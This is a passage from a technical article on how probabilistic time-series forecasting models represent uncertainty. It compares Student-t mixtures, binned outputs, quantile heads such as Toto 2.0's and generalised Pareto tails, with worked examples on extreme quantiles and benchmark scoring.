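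The mixture may have gained partly from the long runs of constant values in Datadog's series. If a series repeats its last value 30% of the time, a mixture can keep one very narrow component at that value, and each tenfold narrowing of that component improves the average log score by 0.3 × log 10 ≈ 0.69 nats while barely changing the CRPS. This explanation would also fit the near tie in calibration that Adler and colleagues found between Student-t, mixture and quantile heads.

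### Bins

For a binned distribution, the forecaster divides the range of outcomes into bins, and the network outputs a probability pₖ for each one. The density inside a bin of width wₖ is pₖ/wₖ, so the log score for an outcome in that bin is −log pₖ + log wₖ. Because the widths are fixed, the distribution has no scale that can shrink, and training becomes a classification problem in which the network predicts which bin contains the outcome. The histogram outputs in the study by Schulz and colleagues work this way.

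A binned distribution can have any number of peaks and any skew, at the resolution of its bins, but it handles the tails poorly. Suppose demand errors follow a Student-t with ν = 5 and a standard deviation of 300 MW, and the bins are 100 MW wide and run from −900 to 900 MW. About 1.2% of outcomes, or four evenings a year, fall outside the bins. The forecast gives those outcomes no probability, so their log score is infinite. The last bin on the upper side, from 800 to 900 MW, contains 0.33% of outcomes, or roughly one evening a year, so a year of evening forecasts provides very little data for estimating its probability.

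Wider outer bins cover more outcomes but flatten the density inside them. A forecaster can also attach a formula, such as half a Gaussian, to each outermost bin. That formula then determines the probability of extremes, as it would with a single fixed shape.

### Quantiles, and why Toto 2.0 switched to them

A quantile head instead fixes the probabilities and predicts the values. For each level α it outputs one number q, and training minimises the quantile loss. Every outcome above q pulls it up with strength α, and every outcome below pulls it down with strength 1 − α. The pulls balance when a share α of outcomes lies below q. An outcome's distance from q does not affect its pull, so in the six-value example, changing 160 to 1,600 would not move the 80% quantile.

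Datadog's Toto 2.0 models use a quantile head instead of Toto 1.0's Student-t mixture. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mixture worked well at Toto 1.0's size of 151 million parameters but failed in two ways with larger models and broader data. It became numerically unstable when values inside the network were large, and it diverged when predictions approached zero. The paper traces the divergence to the variance term in the density's normalising factor, which is probably the shrinking-scale fault again. The quantile loss can never fall below zero, so narrowing a forecast cannot lower it without limit.

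Toto 2.0 comes in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and all of them predict nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The change of head brought new problems:

- Nothing forces the 80% quantile to be above the 70% one, so the model sorts its nine outputs before issuing a forecast.
- The gradient of the quantile loss shows the direction of an error but not its size. Khwaja and colleagues argue that this suits the usual optimiser, AdamW, badly, and they changed to another one.
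- Toto 1.0 drew 256 simulated futures, which also give the distribution of a total over several steps. Toto 2.0 gives separate quantiles for each step. For very long forecasts it works in blocks and feeds its own median back in as if it were an observation, which leaves the uncertainty of earlier blocks out of the input to later ones.

The largest gap is the outer 10% on each side, where the model makes no forecast and the nine quantiles hardly constrain the distribution. The table compares a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 300 MW to a Student-t with ν = 5, scaled to have the same 90% quantile. The figures are distances above the centre.

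| Quantile | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76 MW | 70 MW |
| 70% | 157 MW | 146 MW |
| 80% | 252 MW | 240 MW |
| 90% | 384 MW | 384 MW |
| 99% | 698 MW | 877 MW |
| 99.9% | 927 MW | 1,535 MW |

Up to the 90% quantile, the two shapes differ by at most 13 MW, which is easily within the error of a real network. At 99% they differ by 179 MW. Someone who needs the 99% quantile but has only the nine quantiles must choose between such shapes with no further information from the model. Khwaja and colleagues themselves list tail behaviour among the areas where foundation models still trail classical methods.

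### What a GIFT-Eval score can show

GIFT-Eval is a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail, weather and finance, and developers of foundation models compete on its leaderboard. The largest Toto 2.0 model has an average CRPS rank of 20.3, compared with 35.1 for Toto 1.0 (lower is better). This improvement is not necessarily due to quantile heads.

The score approximates CRPS by averaging quantile losses over a finite set of levels and scaling by the size of the outcomes, which Cohen and colleagues describe as standard practice. The levels are probably the nine from 10% to 90%, since leading models such as Toto 2.0 output only those. If so, the score doesn't measure accuracy in the outer 10% on either side, and a model's forecast of the 99% quantile has no effect on its rank.

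An exact CRPS would not help much with the tails. For a correct Gaussian forecast, the quantile levels below 10% and above 90% contribute about 7% of the expected CRPS, and those below 1% and above 99% contribute about 0.1%. A badly wrong 99% quantile would raise the CRPS less than a slightly worse median would.

Leaderboard gains are weak evidence about which output head is better, even for quantiles between 10% and 90%. Between the two versions of Toto, Datadog also changed the optimiser, the training data, the decoding method and the length of the input segments. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) kept a quantile head throughout and changed only the training. Giving the model 8,192 past values instead of 2,048 cut its CRPS from 0.500 to 0.480. Hiding long stretches of the series during training, instead of short scattered ones, cut it from 0.514 to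 0.480. With a good training recipe, the paper's standard transformer scored about as well as Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1, and the differences were not statistically significant. A gap of several percent between two models can easily come from choices unrelated to the output head.

### A separate model for the extreme tail

A forecaster can keep a flexible output for ordinary outcomes and splice a formula onto each end. The generalised Pareto distribution, which Pasche and colleagues used to extend conformal intervals, is the usual choice. If a share p₀ of outcomes lies below the threshold u, the quantile at a higher level p is

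$$q_p=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

where β sets the width of the tail and ξ its weight. Each tail has its own β and ξ, so skew is no obstacle. The threshold could be the 90% quantile of a nine-quantile head. The forecaster would then fit β and ξ to the amounts by which past outcomes exceeded that quantile, divided by the width of each forecast so that calm and volatile days are comparable.

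The fit of ξ is the weak point. In the earlier example of demand errors with ν = 5, a threshold at the 95% quantile is 468 MW above the centre, and errors beyond it exceed it by 203 MW on average. The table shows the quantiles for three values of ξ, with β chosen in each case to match that average.

| ξ | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 796 MW | 1,264 MW |
| 0.2 (the theoretical value, 1/ν) | 777 MW | 1,434 MW |
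| 0.4 | 744 MW | 1,622 MW |
| True distribution | 782 MW | 1,369 MW |

With 1,000 past errors, 50 exceed the threshold and the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, so all three values of ξ are plausible estimates from the same data. The 99% quantile is within 5% of the true value in every row because about ten errors lie beyond it, but the 99.9% quantile varies by more than 350 MW across the rows.

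The 99.9% quantile in the ξ = 0.2 row is also off, by 65 MW, because a Student-t tail is only approximately a generalised Pareto at this threshold. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer errors to fit. The density also jumps at the threshold unless the fit forces the two parts to meet. This jump matters for the log score but hardly for quantiles.

### Evidence for keeping a formula

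Quantile heads have not always won direct comparisons. In *Pushing the Limits of Pre-training for Time Series Forecasting*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a single Student-t, four kinds of quantile head and two normalising flows, which turn a simple distribution into a flexible one through a series of invertible steps. They put each head on the same transformer and trained it on records from large computer clusters run by Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better), which for Google and Alibaba is the CRPS of processor and memory use added together.

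| Head | Microsoft | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Student-t | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.016 |
| Quantile heads | 0.117–0.124 | 0.113–0.119 | 0.016–0.017 |
| Normalising flows | not applicable | 0.157–0.180 | 0.077–0.081 |

Woo and colleagues concluded that the Student-t was a simple and robust choice, but it was clearly better than quantile heads only on the Microsoft data. On the Google data, one quantile head was slightly better than the Student-t, and the scores of an earlier version of the model had varied by about 0.009 between training runs.

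The Microsoft result probably reflects training more than shape. The quantile heads' central forecasts were also much worse there, with a percentage error of 0.135 to 0.141 against 0.094 for the Student-t. A quantile head can represent a median just as well, so those networks seem to have learned less from the data. They were trained with AdamW, which Khwaja and colleagues later found to be a poor match for the quantile loss. Gerald Woo and Chenghao Liu, who led the 2023 study, also co-authored Toto 2.0, and by 2026 quantile heads had become standard in the leading models. The 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest, but it still suggests that changing the head without changing the training recipe can make forecasts worse.

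A stronger argument for a formula is that the forecaster may not know in advance which quantile a decision will need. For this reason, *CENTILE* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a mixture of six Student-t components in its model of telemetry, the measurements that computers and networks report about themselves. In one application, the model sets the capacity of network links for the next hour. If a unit of missing capacity costs 49 times as much as a unit of spare capacity, the cheapest choice is the 98% quantile of demand. If the ratio rises to 199, it is the 99.5% quantile. A quantile head would need a new output and more training to add the second quantile, whereas both can be computed from the mixture.

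The second application, scheduling jobs on the Fugaku supercomputer, can require even higher quantiles. The scheduler reserves machines for a large job based on how long the running jobs will take. If ten jobs must finish first and the reservation should hold with 95% probability, allowing each job a 0.5% chance of overrunning is enough to guarantee this, which means using the 99.5% quantile of each running time. But Zhang and colleagues got the best schedules in their tests from the 50% and 60% quantiles, so those results are not evidence about the tails.

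Their test on network traffic is more informative. They set capacity at various quantiles of the forecast for a national internet provider and counted how often traffic exceeded it. They compared the results with those from Chronos-Bolt, whose quantiles stop at 90%.

| Quantile | Intended rate | Chronos-Bolt | CENTILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 48.7% | 42.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 23.0% | 17.5% |
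| 90% | 10% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 95% | 5% | no forecast | 4.7% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that outcomes exceeded CENTILE's forecasts less often than Chronos-Bolt's at every level. At the median, this makes CENTILE worse calibrated, because its forecast was too high for 57% of outcomes rather than the intended 50%. At the 90% and 95% levels, it was close to the intended rates. The comparison is also uneven because CENTILE had trained on earlier traffic from the same network and Chronos-Bolt had not.

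Zhang and colleagues compared CENTILE at the 99% quantile with two networks of similar size trained on the same traffic. CENTILE's quantile loss was 0.029 one hour ahead and 0.033 four hours ahead, against 0.031 and 0.037 for the better of the two networks. At 24 hours, CENTILE and the better network tied at 0.035, although CENTILE's CRPS was 6% lower. Zhang and colleagues credit the mixture head, but the networks also differed in their attention layers, so the test does not isolate the head's effect. With 3,000 test windows, only about 30 outcomes should exceed a correct 99% quantile at each horizon, so the results are encouraging but limited evidence of how such models perform at the extremes.

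A quantile computed from a mixture is still only as accurate as the mixture's tail. CENTILE estimates its quantiles from 2,048 random draws, so its 99% quantile is roughly the 20th largest draw and a 99.9% quantile would be the second largest. Computing the quantiles by numerical search on the mixture's cumulative distribution would remove the sampling noise, but they would still depend on the fitted ν. CENTILE also models the logarithm of traffic, so its traffic forecasts have valid quantiles but an infinite mean.

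### Which output suits which situation

The choice between a fixed formula and a flexible output usually depends more on the amount of data than on the shape of the distribution, because a flexible output is worse than a slightly wrong formula when there is too little data to estimate it.

| Situation | Output to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred past errors | Gaussian, or Student-t with ν fixed | Freer outputs have more parameters than the data can determine |
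| Skewed outcomes, moderate data | Skewed Student-t, or a censored family if there is a hard limit | One or two extra parameters fix the main fault |
| Skewed or two-peaked outcomes, plenty of data, decisions between the 10% and 90% quantiles | Quantile head | It trains stably and assumes no shape in that range |
| Two peaks, or a quantile level that may change later | Mixture of Student-t components | It gives a whole distribution, if training is stable |
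| Decisions that depend on rare extremes | Student-t or Student-t mixture, or a generalised Pareto tail on another output | Nine quantiles from 10% to 90% contain no forecast of the extremes |
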